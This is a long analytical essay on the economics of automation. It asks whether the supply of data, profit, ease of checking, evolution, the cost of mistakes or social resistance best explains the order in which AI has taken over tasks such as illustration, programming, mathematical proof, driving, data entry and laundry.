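Goldberg describes robotics as split into two camps. One believes enough data will produce general-purpose robots. The other relies on what Goldberg calls good old-fashioned engineering, dividing a job into parts and solving each with explicit geometry and physics. Goldberg agrees that learning from data will win eventually, but argues that engineering is the faster way to get robots into paid work, where they can collect data. As a co-founder of Ambi, Goldberg has a financial interest in that argument, but there are good reasons to think data isn't the only limit.

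The most obvious reason is that many robots have little or no feeling in their hands, whereas people can find a spoon at the bottom of a sink full of soapy water without looking. Rivière and Denain describe a Physical Intelligence robot without force sensing that took about five times as long as a person to unlock a door with a key. NEO's hands have touch sensors and can control how hard they grip, but Vargas (2026) notes in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still can't reliably use them for everyday chores on its own. Better hands would also improve the training data, because a teleoperated robot with a sense of touch can record what it feels, which ordinary video can't capture.

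Reliability is harder still. A robot that puts away 20 dishes every evening with a 99% success rate would break about 73 dishes a year if every failure broke one. The best scores from human video are far below 99%, and Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time across a set of difficult tasks that included the door key.

Some warehouse robots do exceed 99%. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers, and Amazon's Vulcan picks items as different as books and bags of sweets. They succeed partly because the warehouse suits them. Vulcan, for example, barely moves and works in an area without people. Herbert Simon observed long ago that a controlled environment can replace flexibility. Homes don't offer that control, since people buy new pans and leave shoes on the floor.

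Much skilled manual work, such as construction, is late for the same reason as household chores. Construction robots mostly handle single steps such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying. In the most advanced attempt at assembling flat-pack furniture that Rivière and Denain found, a robot held planks in position while a person put in the screws. Goldberg expects the trades to be safe from robots for a long time.

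Safety and price limit home robots in ways that data can't directly change. NEO has a soft body and moves slowly, which makes it safer around children but limits what it can do. It costs $20,000, but most Americans told YouGov they would pay at most $1,000. Rivière and Denain think, however, that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but this matters less because they can work while people are out.

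Evidence since Goldberg wrote has strengthened the case that more data will make robots more capable. Robots have learned more from videos of people than might be expected, given that video doesn't record force, and companies can collect it far faster than teleoperation data. But the same results show that robots that usually succeed are still far from reliable enough for a household to trust, and limits in touch and hardware may account for much of that gap.

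That gap also matters for the Oxford forecast, in which AI experts expected machines to be able to do 39% of domestic work by 2033. Americans spend 53 minutes a day on laundry and kitchen work, but only 10 of those on laundry, so a robot that did all the laundry would save about 19% of that time. To reach 39%, robots would also have to cook or clean kitchens. They may be able to do the cleaning within seven years if the footage keeps growing. Cooking is much further off, but few people are eager to have robots do it.

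## How do markets decide which data gets produced?

Markets produce data about a task mainly when the records are a free by-product of work that someone already sells, or when automating the task would save enough in wages to cover the cost of creating the records. How much people dislike the task matters only if it changes what they earn for doing it or what they would pay to avoid it. Data also differs from most goods in ways that make its price a poor guide to its value.

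### A good that many can use at once

Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, call data "nonrival" because any number of firms can use the same records at the same time without using them up. By contrast, if one person eats a kilogram of rice or takes up an hour of an accountant's time, nobody else can have it.

One of their examples is software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer from photographs. Suppose that ten hospitals each have 10,000 labelled photographs, and that the software's usefulness grows with the square root of the number of photographs it learns from. Pooling them would make each hospital's software √10, or about 3.2, times as useful, and every hospital would still have its own photographs. VoxEU's *Consumers should own their data* contrasts this with the world's best radiologist, whom hospitals can't all share.

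The hospitals may still refuse to pool their photographs. Jones and Tonetti argue that firms hoard data that would do more good if shared, because selling it can help a competitor overtake them. For example, each developer of self-driving cars collects its own driving records, so several companies pay to record much the same roads. In the economists' simulations, data came closer to its best use when consumers owned it and could sell it to several firms.

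Much data also costs little extra to produce, because it is a by-product of ordinary business. In *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026), a firm gets new data points in proportion to how much it produces. The data helps the firm predict things such as demand, so its products improve and it produces more, which brings in more data. A firm that starts with very little data may stay small, because its profits are too low to justify producing much, so it collects little data and its profits stay low.

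A company can get data by selling at a loss and treating the loss as an investment. It can also give away an app in exchange for information about its users. Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate that official figures for American GDP were 3 to 6% too low in each year from 2003 to 2018 because they left out the value of such exchanges. The same logic may explain why companies sell household robots that still need remote operators.

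### A model of data and automation

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, turn the claim that data sets the pace of automation into a model of a whole economy. The economy makes one final product by combining a great many tasks, and either workers or capital (machines and computing power) can do each task. The model repeats four steps:

1. The amount of task i that one unit of capital can do is f_i × D_i^η. D_i is the data about that task, and f_i is how useful the data is to a machine.
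2. Producers compare the cost of doing the task with capital and with labour, and choose the cheaper.
3. Every unit of the task that anyone does adds one unit to D_i, whether a person or a machine did it.
4. The extra data makes capital more productive at the task, which changes the comparison in step 2.

Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and settles ten invoices an hour, so each invoice costs $3. An hour of machine time costs $6, f is 0.1 and η is 0.5. Trained on 100 past invoices, the machine settles 0.1 × √100 = 1 invoice an hour, at a cost of $6. Trained on 400, it settles two an hour at $3 each, which matches the clerk, and with more training data it becomes cheaper. Real systems need far more examples, and in the full model wages and the price of capital also change.

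The exponent η measures the returns to data and lies between 0 and 1. Ten times as much data makes capital 3.2 times as productive if η is 0.5, but only 1.6 times as productive if η is 0.2. Farboodi and colleagues base these diminishing returns on the scaling laws for language models, in which each further improvement takes more data than the last.

The other important number is σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, producers use σ% more of it relative to the other. Cooking and washing up in a restaurant have a σ below 1, because cheaper cooking doesn't reduce the need for clean plates. Online advertisements and printed posters probably have a σ above 1, because a firm can switch between them as prices change.

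### When a head start grows

A task with more data keeps pulling further ahead if ση is greater than 1. Having 1% more data makes capital η% more productive at the task, so the task's cost falls by about η%. Producers then use about ση% more of it, and the flow of new data rises by the same amount. If ση is less than 1, that flow rises by less than 1%, so the lead shrinks.

The model's main condition is whether σ exceeds 1/η. If it does not, capital eventually takes over almost every task, whatever data each one started with. If it does, and tasks differ enough in how useful their data is, automation stops partway. Capital concentrates on a few tasks with a lot of data, and people keep doing the rest.

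When σ is below 1/η, the ratio of data between two tasks settles at a fixed value. Once capital does both tasks, the ratio of their outputs is the ratio of capital's productivity at each, raised to the power σ. In the long run nearly all data comes from this output, so the ratio of data must equal the ratio of output:

D_i/D_j = (f_i/f_j)^σ × (D_i/D_j)^(ση)

Solving for the ratio gives

D_i/D_j = (f_i/f_j)^(σ/(1 − ση)).

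For example, let σ and η both be 0.5, and let data be eight times as useful to a machine in programming as in washing up. The exponent is 0.5/(1 − 0.25) = 2/3, and 8^(2/3) = 4, so programming gets four times as much data. Capital is then 8 × √4 = 16 times as productive at programming. But the economy needs both tasks, so washing up gets four times as much capital as programming, which keeps the gap in data from widening.

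The result changes dramatically as tasks become better substitutes. The table keeps η at 0.5 and the difference in f at eightfold:

| σ | Exponent | Long-run ratio of data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 262,144 |
| Above 2 | None | Grows without limit |

Farboodi and colleagues don't estimate σ or η from real economies. They suggest that productivity might be the reciprocal of a model's error, an assumption they call "substantial!" Under that assumption, the corrected Chinchilla formula's data exponent of 0.366 would make η about 0.37 and the threshold for σ about 2.7. Tasks as different as laundry and bookkeeping can't replace each other nearly that easily, because they meet different needs. If the model is right, the case in which capital eventually takes over nearly everything is therefore more relevant to broad kinds of work. The other case is more plausible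 for tasks that meet the same need, such as two ways of advertising a shop.

When σ is below 1/η, wages rise at first, because better machines make the remaining human work more valuable, but eventually stop growing. In the paper's phrase, labour "trains its own replacement": the tasks that people still do are in demand, so people do a lot of them, and this produces the data that lets machines take over. When σ is above 1/η and automation stops partway, wages can grow without limit.

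### A slow finish and an uneven start

Even when capital eventually takes over nearly everything, it takes a very long time to reach the last tasks. In the long run, the share of tasks that people do shrinks in proportion to

t^(−η/(1 − η))

where t is time. With η at 0.5 the exponent is −1, so each halving of the share doubles the total time the process has taken. With η at 0.2 the exponent is −0.25, and each halving multiplies the total time by 16. In one simulation, automation proceeded fairly steadily until machines did about 95% of tasks and then slowed. People keep the last tasks because they are cheaper than machines at them, even though machines could do the work.

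This slowdown depends on a fixed supply of capital. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy build more machines from what it produces, output becomes infinite within a finite time and machines take over everything. Infinite output is impossible in a real economy, so the result is best interpreted as a sign that data and capital strongly reinforce each other. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper on American growth, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links", the tasks that slow down all the others, would limit this growth.

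The model so far assumes that data about one task is useless for every other. With transfer between tasks, the data available for a task becomes a weighted sum of the data about all tasks, where each weight measures how much one task's data helps with another. If programming data helps a machine to use spreadsheets, and spreadsheet data helps it to do the accounts, then programming data helps with accounting even if it has no direct use there. If such chains connect all tasks strongly enough, capital eventually takes over nearly everything, even where σ is above 1/η. The paper treats the strength of these links as an open question, and in its simulations transfer makes little difference to the long-run speed of automation.

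Transfer can also make the early stages more uneven. Farboodi and colleagues divide the economy into a core of tasks with a lot of data, such as software, and a periphery with much less. Data from the core helps other core tasks much more than it helps the periphery. Machines therefore take over the core first and the periphery later, as useful data gradually spreads to it. They add that stronger links within the core can delay automation in the periphery, because the core becomes so productive that it attracts the available capital.

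However, the paper's formula implies that this delay occurs only when core and periphery are substitutes. Suppose that each contains half the tasks, that capital and labour are equally plentiful, and that a worker's productivity is 1. Capital takes over the periphery once its productivity there reaches P^((σ − 1)/σ), where P is its productivity in the core. If P quadruples, the required productivity doubles when σ is 2 but falls to a quarter when σ is 0.5. In the second case, extra software is worth little without more of everything else, so capital becomes cheaper to use elsewhere. Rapid progress in programming would therefore not hold back household robots by attracting all the capital, unless software could substitute for housework such as washing clothes. The more serious obstacle is that programming doesn't produce useful data for training a robot's hands.

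### When the market collects the wrong mix

In this model the market generally produces the wrong mix of data, because each producer is tiny and everyone can use its data for free. A producer therefore has no reason to do more of a task today to create data that would help others later.

To find out which data the market neglects, Farboodi and colleagues imagine a planner who divides capital between tasks so as to maximise output over time, giving less weight to the distant future. They simplify the economy to two groups of tasks that differ only in how much data they start with, and they leave out workers altogether. The answer depends on the same threshold as before:

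| Substitution between tasks | What the planner does, compared with the market |
|---|---|
| σ below 1/η | Puts more capital into the data-poor tasks, at least at first |
| σ equal to 1/η | The same as the market |
| σ above 1/η | Puts more capital into the data-rich tasks |

When tasks are hard to substitute, the data-poor ones limit total output. Moving capital to them lowers output today, because machines are less productive there, but it produces the scarce data sooner. If σ is below 1, the planner may move some capital back later. In a simulation that included workers, with σ at 0.5, the planner's choice also sped up automation. When tasks are easy to substitute, the economy needs less of the data-poor ones, so the planner favors tasks that already have plenty of data.

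Washing up and programming are poor substitutes, so a planner would probably want more data about washing up than the market provides. But nobody in the model dislikes work. The amount of labour is fixed, workers have no preference between tasks, and the planner cares only about output. A planner who favoured data about scrubbing floors because it was scarce would also favour equally scarce data about sculpture. The model therefore supports collecting data about disliked tasks only when that data is scarce.

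The inefficiency also depends on who owns the data. Farboodi and Veldkamp assume that firms own their data and can sell it, and in their basic model the market outcome is efficient, even though data is a by-product that several firms can use. An owner who can use or sell data later has a reason to produce it now. In practice, someone who posts a useful answer online usually earns nothing when a language model learns from it, which is close to the free sharing that Farboodi, Koh and Xia assume. A company's invoices are private, so the greater danger is the hoarding that Jones and Tonetti describe.

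Several of the model's other assumptions are more optimistic about data than the evidence warrants. One is that data never goes out of date, although a company's approval rules, for example, may change every year. Others are that productivity can rise without limit and that the set of tasks never changes. If new tasks kept appearing, people would have an advantage at them until enough data had built up.

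The assumption that all work leaves data matters most for housework. People have washed dishes for centuries without producing anything a robot could learn from. Farboodi and colleagues partly allow for this, since a low f can also mean that a task leaves few usable records for each unit of work. With η at 0.5, an eightfold difference in f corresponds to a 64-fold difference in the rate of recording, because √64 = 8. But f must be above zero for every task, and nobody in the model can raise it. In reality, paying people to wear cameras while they wash up raises f. The proof that machines eventually take over every task therefore does not cover tasks that leave no record until someone decides to make one.

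The paper calls such cases a "cold start" problem and suggests including them by subtracting a constant C from f × D^η. Capital then can't do the task until D reaches (C/f)^(1/η). If C/f is 10, this takes 100 units of data when η is 0.5 and 100,000 when η is 0.2. Someone has to supply that data before machines can start producing their own, and AI companies already hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to do so. According to the paper, by-product data should take over once machines can do a task. The model leaves out the costs that determine whether anyone pays for the first batch.

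### Which datasets pay for themselves

A company that wants a machine to do a particular task often has to pay for data, engineering and training before the machine does any useful work. These costs are the same whether the system replaces one hour of labour or a million. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) use "minimum viable scale" to mean the scale at which a system becomes as cheap as people. They estimated it for 414 visual tasks in American businesses, such as inspecting products for damage.

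The engineering costs, taken from an earlier project, were $1.765 million to build a system and about $243,000 a year to maintain it. At a 5% discount rate, a system that lasts five years has to save about $630,000 a year to cover these costs. A bakery that could save $14,000 a year by having a camera check its ingredients is too small to justify its own system. About 45 such bakeries would have to share one, even if the data and computing were free.

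Automation would be worthwhile for only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks if each firm had to build its own system, but for 88% if one system could do a task for the whole economy. Sharing a system is difficult, however, because firms may not want to release the data, and a system trained in one firm may not work in another. For example, one manufacturer wanted software to recognise its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, but a general model is unlikely to have seen enough of those parts.

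Svanberg and colleagues also estimated how much of this work would be worth automating if data and computing were free and only a small engineering team were needed. The share rose from 23% to 49%. More than half of the work would still have stayed with people, because it was too scattered across small firms and minor parts of people's jobs to justify the cost of the engineering. This is strong evidence that having the data isn't enough for automation to follow. The costs date from 2022 and 2023, though, and AI agents that write code have probably made the engineering much cheaper since.

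High accuracy makes datasets especially expensive. In the formula that Svanberg and colleagues used, a vision system's error rate is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.12. Halving the error rate therefore takes 2^(1/0.12), or about 320, times as much data, so the last few percentage points of accuracy can easily cost more than all the earlier ones. However, the formula comes from systems with accuracies of up to 95%, and about 40% of the tasks needed more than that, so the costs for those tasks are uncertain.

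A firm can avoid that expense by having a machine do most of a task and a person do the rest. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, add this option to the calculation. They use a survey of 3,778 people who knew the jobs to find out how accurate workers have to be. They estimate that about 11% of the pay for visual work is worth automating when each firm builds its own system, with 8.4 percentage points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small.

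Sharing a system matters much more than the choice between partial and full automation. If each industry group shared a single system, 96.7% of the pay would be worth automating, and if the whole economy shared one, 99.6% would be, nearly all of it worth automating fully. The 2024 study used a different method, so the drop from 23% to 11% doesn't mean that automation became less attractive.

The complexity of the judgement also matters. With the same modest amount of data and training, a system could replace about 80% of the human effort in a choice between two answers, such as damaged or undamaged, but only 35% in a choice among 500. At the level of industry groups, Li and colleagues found it worth automating nearly all the visual work of airport security screeners, who mostly sort images into a few categories. It was worth automating less than half the visual work of zoologists, who may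 have to tell hundreds of species apart.

*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that differences in scale account for about 63% of the variation between visual tasks in how well AI competes with people on cost. An earlier draft put the figure at roughly three-quarters. The paper projects that vision systems will spread to 23% of firms by 2035 as computing gets cheaper. Those firms would employ 60% of workers, so large firms would still be well ahead of small ones in adoption.

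All these estimates cover computer vision, which usually needs new training for each use. Language models are cheaper to adapt because one model can handle many kinds of writing, and firms often already have relevant text, such as emails and customer-support chats. This gives writing and programming a further advantage, because an AI company can pay for training once and sell the result to millions of customers, while a firm that wants a camera to recognise its own products must pay most of the cost itself.

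### Pay, and work that nobody pays for

The possible saving from automating a task is the number of people who do it, multiplied by their pay and by the share of their time it takes. Programming employs many people, pays them well and takes up much of their time. Tax preparers in WORKBank wanted to hand off scheduling appointments more than almost anything else, but the possible saving is small because the task takes up little of their day, often in a small office. A dataset for it would probably pay for itself only if one product could serve thousands of offices.

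High pay can also attract automation even when the gain in productivity is small. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that American firms have often used automation to replace workers without degrees who earned more than others with similar qualifications, according to MIT News' *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*. This lowered those workers' earnings but did little for productivity, and Acemoglu calls it "inefficient targeting". A firm deciding which data to collect has the same incentive, because replacing a highly paid worker saves it the same amount whether the wage reflects bargaining power or the difficulty of the work.

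People are not paid to do their own housework, and Svanberg and colleagues left private households out of their calculations. But millions of homes need the same chores done, so many robots could use the same training data. At the wages reported for filming chores in India, a million hours of footage would cost only $2.60 per robot if the cost were split across a million robots.

The robot itself is a much bigger expense, and sharing data doesn't reduce it. A $20,000 robot that lasted five years would cost $4,000 a year. Americans spend an average of 10 minutes a day on laundry, or about 61 hours a year. If someone valued that time at $15 an hour, a robot that did only the laundry would be worth about $900 a year to them. One that also did the cooking and the washing up would save 53 minutes a day and be worth about $4,800 a year. Most Americans told YouGov they would pay no more than $1,000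 in total for a household robot, so they may value their time at much less than $15 an hour, or doubt that the robot would do the work.

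## Could something other than data explain the order?

Ease of checking results explains AI's recent progress in programming and mathematics better than the supply of recorded examples does. It can't explain why AI learned illustration and prose early, since no program can mark a poem right or wrong. Evolution, the consequences of mistakes, legal and contractual limits, and audience resistance each explain part of the order too, but all but evolution mostly affect whether people use a machine, not what it can do.

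### Tasks with checkable results

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm the answer in a minute. According to Wei, AI learns a task most easily when it has five properties:

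1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The check closely tracks the solution's real quality.
5. It is possible to rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts. If a program can check attempts for almost nothing, a developer can run 5,000 of them, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

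1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%.

Reinforcement learning can then make such successes more common without anyone having to record a person solving the problem. But if a person had to read every attempt, that would probably cost more than hiring someone to do the task.

In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that older software automated what programmers could specify, while AI automates what they can verify. A system can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts and get an automatic score. A real robot can't make enough attempts at folding laundry, because it can fold only one shirt at a time and someone has to crumple the shirt again afterward.

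Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers choose tests they can mark. Wei also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. AI could be just as good at work that nobody has found a way to test.

Being easy to check also isn't enough to make a task easy for AI. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach describes models that are extraordinarily good at code and mathematics but can't tell whether you should walk to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is easy to check, since you need to bring the car to wash it, but a model can practise such questions only if someone turns them into exercises.

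### From Go to mathematics

The clearest case of learning without human examples is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The original AlphaGo learned partly from the moves of human experts. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes how its successor started with only the rules. It played against itself, searching ahead to choose each move, and a neural network learned to predict which moves the search would choose and who would win. As the network improved, it made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from. AlphaGo Zero then beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

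Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reports that David Silver, who led the work, concluded that algorithms matter much more than big data. That is true of Go, where the rules fully describe the game and determine who has won, but an expense claim has no such rules. The article suggests that the method might spread to fields that computers can simulate well, such as protein folding.

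Mathematics is a better test because it is open-ended but still checkable. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. In October 2026 OpenAI published papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved about 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

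A month later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than people had ever written in the language. Formal proof therefore had few recorded examples compared with ordinary prose, but AI still reached the top of the field.

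Events in the same week showed that a Lean proof takes much less work to check than a written one. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Lean community confirmed Alpöge's proof a day after its release, although written versions would have run to more than 250,000 pages. On the day of that release, another mathematician posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. An expert had been reading that draft for months. Within about eight hours of its publication, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

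### How much the mathematics relied on human text

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the systems behind these results started with a great deal of human knowledge. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes comparisons between AI's progress in mathematics and its earlier victories in chess and Go. Those comparisons are apt for the level of performance but misleading about how the systems reached it. Claude, a language model, learned from existing text, including mathematics, before it practised anything.

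The proofs also use what mathematicians had already published:

- When OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, it used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", as the mathematician Timothy Gowers put it in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.
- The most important of the October papers proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also introduces a new technique.
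- An AI-assisted result on fluid equations in September built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Terence Tao's *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026).
- The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to use modern work in several large areas of number theory and geometry, as Tao notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

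Alpöge also guided Claude over months of repeated work, whereas OpenAI's model produced most of its October results from a single prompt. Expert guidance is another human contribution that a count of training examples would not include.

These proofs therefore show that easy checking can make up for a shortage of one kind of record, such as formal proofs, when a model has plenty of related text, but not that it can replace human text altogether. We also can't tell from a Lean certificate how the model learned to find the proof. Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete certificate, so the model could evidently also write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

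Easy checking also can't explain which problems the model solved. All 4,000 could be checked in much the same way, yet the model fully solved only about 6% of them. The rest may have been harder, or the published mathematics may have been less useful for solving them.

Checks also take work to build. Someone had to define the Riemann hypothesis in Lean before a computer could confirm that Alpöge's code proved it. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* warns that verification might be harder than training the models. The simulated office in *OSWorld 2.0* supports that warning, since two people had to complete every task to make sure the scoring worked. A task's verifiability, like the supply of data, therefore depends partly on what someone has paid for.

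### Why checking can't explain prose and pictures

Karpathy lists creative work among the tasks where AI lags, because it can't be scored automatically. But AI was producing usable advertisements and illustrations by 2022, before it could handle most paperwork, and advertising and illustration are two of the trades where it has most clearly replaced people. Karpathy says AI can also learn by imitation, but calls this a weaker means of training. Imitation was enough for ordinary prose and pictures because people had published so many examples.

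A defender of Wei's law could reply that pictures are easy to check. A shopkeeper who needs a poster can look at ten and choose one in seconds. This makes an imperfect image generator worth using once it has been trained, but Wei's law concerns how AI becomes good at the task. People are also too slow and too subjective to score millions of practice attempts, although developers do use people's ratings to improve a model that can already produce pictures.

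Data therefore seems to matter most in pretraining, and ease of checking seems to matter most when models learn through practice. Leech and colleagues recall that five years ago AI systems struggled with simple school word problems. Their training data already included plenty of mathematics, so the supply of text alone can't explain what they have learned to do since.

### Skills that evolution refined

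Hans Moravec's explanation for the paradox named after him is that natural selection has had far longer to improve our ability to see and move than our ability to do algebra. Washing a glass is difficult, but it feels easy because we evolved the abilities it requires. Most of us do algebra slowly and badly, so a machine doesn't have to be very good at it to beat us.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil turned this into a forecast in 2024. As Schaal explains it, Erdil's argument implies that tasks are easier to automate when people's performance on them varies widely. Nearly everyone can pick up a cup, but few can prove a theorem, which suggests that evolution has not had time to perfect theorem proving. Erdil predicted that AI would be early to take over scientific research, software engineering, management, and art that doesn't require physical skill.

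Events have supported much of this forecast. AI does a growing share of programming and illustration, and it now solves famous mathematical problems. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) calls this mathematical success the moment when AI overtook people in arguably the most difficult kind of mental work. People were still folding their own shirts at the time, as Moravec would have expected. The forecast for management is less certain, because AI does many management tasks but has taken over few managers' entire jobs.

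Evolution explains much less about the order of desk work. Writing a poem, filing a tax return and proving a theorem are all recent skills, so their age gives no reason for poems to come first. Schaal's index allows a rough test because it gives separate scores, each out of 2, for data and for variation in people's performance, its stand-in for evolution. After adjusting for eight other measures, an occupation at the top of Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scale scores about 0.74 higher on data than one at the bottom, but only 0.18 higher on variation. Routine office work has lower variation scores and higher data scores, other things equal, so the evolutionary argument predicts that it will be automated later and the data explanation predicts that it will be automated earlier.

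The order in which robots gained skills also counts against the argument. They learned to walk and do backflips while they still dropped glasses, even though walking evolved long before skilled use of the hands and so should be harder to reproduce. Simulators copy the physics of walking well and the physics of grasping badly, so robots could practise walking much more easily than grasping.

However, evolution and data may both help explain why chores are hard to automate. A child is born with a body and brain that evolution has prepared for handling objects, and so needs relatively little practice. A robot has to get the equivalent from engineering, simulation or recorded examples. On this view, robots need so much data because they lack what evolution gave humans, and they haven't had it because recordings are scarce. The experiments with first-person video fit this view, because robots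 improved when companies supplied more recordings, even though humans' evolutionary advantage hadn't changed.

### When mistakes are cheap

People can start using an unreliable machine early if its mistakes have minor consequences for them. Demirer and colleagues' model of office work includes a version of this explanation, because failures in the model lead to lost time and extra checking. A simpler calculation shows how much the severity of the consequences matters.

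Let s be what a success saves, L what a failure costs, and p the chance of failure. The machine is worth using if (1 − p) × s is greater than p × L, which means that

p < s / (s + L).

The figures below are invented, and they leave out the cost of the machine:

| Task | A success saves | A failure costs | Highest failure rate worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | $20 of a writer's time | $0.50 to read and discard it | 98% |
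| Invoice | $3 of a clerk's time | $300 to recover a wrong payment | 1.0% |
| Putting away a plate | 4 cents, or ten seconds at $15 an hour | $5 for a new plate | 0.8% |

A shopkeeper could therefore profit from a language model even if only one in forty of its descriptions was good, while a robot that broke one plate in a hundred would do more harm than good. This helps explain why people used AI for first drafts in 2022 but still don't trust it to make payments. It also fits the order within housework, where robots are closest to being useful at folding clothes, which don't break when dropped.

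The harm a mistake can do doesn't explain why driving was automated before laundry. A mistake on the road can kill someone, while a badly folded shirt does no harm. If potential harm set the order, laundry robots would have come long before robot taxis. Yet Waymo carries paying passengers in several cities, and the best-known household robot still needs a remote operator for some of the laundry.

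Low stakes can still indirectly affect what machines learn, because people will use a poor machine when its mistakes do little harm, and that use can start the data flywheel that Goldberg describes.

### Laws, contracts and audiences

People can also refuse to use a machine that does the work well. Epoch AI criticises most forecasts of automation for asking when AI will be technically able to do a task while neglecting regulation, costs and society's decisions. In a 2022 survey that the review describes, researchers often named nurses, therapists, politicians and chief executives as the last people AI would replace. Patients and voters may want a person in these jobs even if a machine could do them.

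Recorded music is one example. By October 2026 the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). But those tracks made up only 1 to 3% of streams. That share overstates the audience, because up to 85% of streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still holds, real people listening to AI-generated tracks account for as little as 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams on the service.

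Taste only partly explains AI music's small share of listening. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners are less likely to come across them. New songs also compete with decades of older ones, and most new songs by people get few plays too. The figures still show that AI can account for half of production on the busiest days but only a small part of what people listen to. AI learned to make songs whether or not anyone wanted them, but listeners and Deezer decide how much those songs get played.

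Buyers who only need something functional care less about who made it. Listeners may care who is singing, but few customers care who wrote the description of a garden hose. This may be why freelance copywriters lost work quickly. A preference for human work protects it best when the audience can tell who made it, cares who did, and chooses for itself.

Workers can also limit AI by contract. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America reached an agreement, lasting until May 2026, with the American film and television studios. Under it, AI-generated text did not count as literary material, so a studio that gave a writer an AI draft to improve couldn't use the draft to reduce the writer's pay or credit. The studio also had to disclose that the draft came from AI, and it couldn't force writers to use AI. Writers could choose to use it if the studio agreed.

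The agreement made replacing writers less profitable, which can slow automation without making language models any worse at writing scripts. It covered only the guild's members, and most freelancers who write for shops and websites have no union to negotiate for them.

Resistance is weaker where workers find AI useful. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers now disclose help from AI. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which calls for that disclosure and says that credit and responsibility for results belong to people, not automated systems. Its signatories therefore object more to how people assign credit than to the use of AI.

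Resistance can't explain the overall order. Image generators arrived early, though artists have objected loudly to them, while laundry-folding robots have been slower to arrive, though hardly anyone who does their own laundry would object to one. Regulation does help explain why driverless cars have spread slowly, since in many places they need official permission to carry passengers, whereas an image generator needs no such permission to make a poster.

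### Six tasks compared

The table shows when we would expect AI to take over each task under each explanation, relative to the other five tasks. "Profit" means the money that automation could save or earn, including by selling one system to many customers. "Data entry" means only the data entry that older software left to people, such as copying details from an email into a claims system.

| Task | Data | Profit | Easy checking | Evolution | Cost of mistakes | Resistance | What happened |
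|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Early | Middle | Late | Early | Early | Late | **Early:** useful by 2022 |
| Programming | Early | Early | Early | Early | Early | Early | **Early:** useful by 2021 |
| Mathematical proof | Middle | Late | Early | Early | Early | Early | **Middle:** famous problems in 2026 |
| Driving | Middle | Early | Middle | Late | Late | Late | **Middle:** taxis in some cities |
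| Data entry | Late | Middle | Early | Early | Late | Early | **Late:** AI mostly assists |
| Laundry | Late | Late | Late | Late | Early | Early | **Late:** robots still need help |

Data matches the outcome in all six rows, but the marks are judgements made by someone who already knows what happened, so a perfect match deserves some suspicion. Two of the marks for data are especially debatable. Data entry is marked late only because companies keep their records private and those records don't show how clerks did the work. Someone who counted every stored invoice would mark it early, and data would then no longer match the outcome in that row. Proof is marked in the middle because mathematicians have published many papers but little Lean code. If only Lean code counted, proof would be late. With both marks changed, data would match four rows out of six.

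Programming can't help us choose between the explanations, because they all predict that it comes early.

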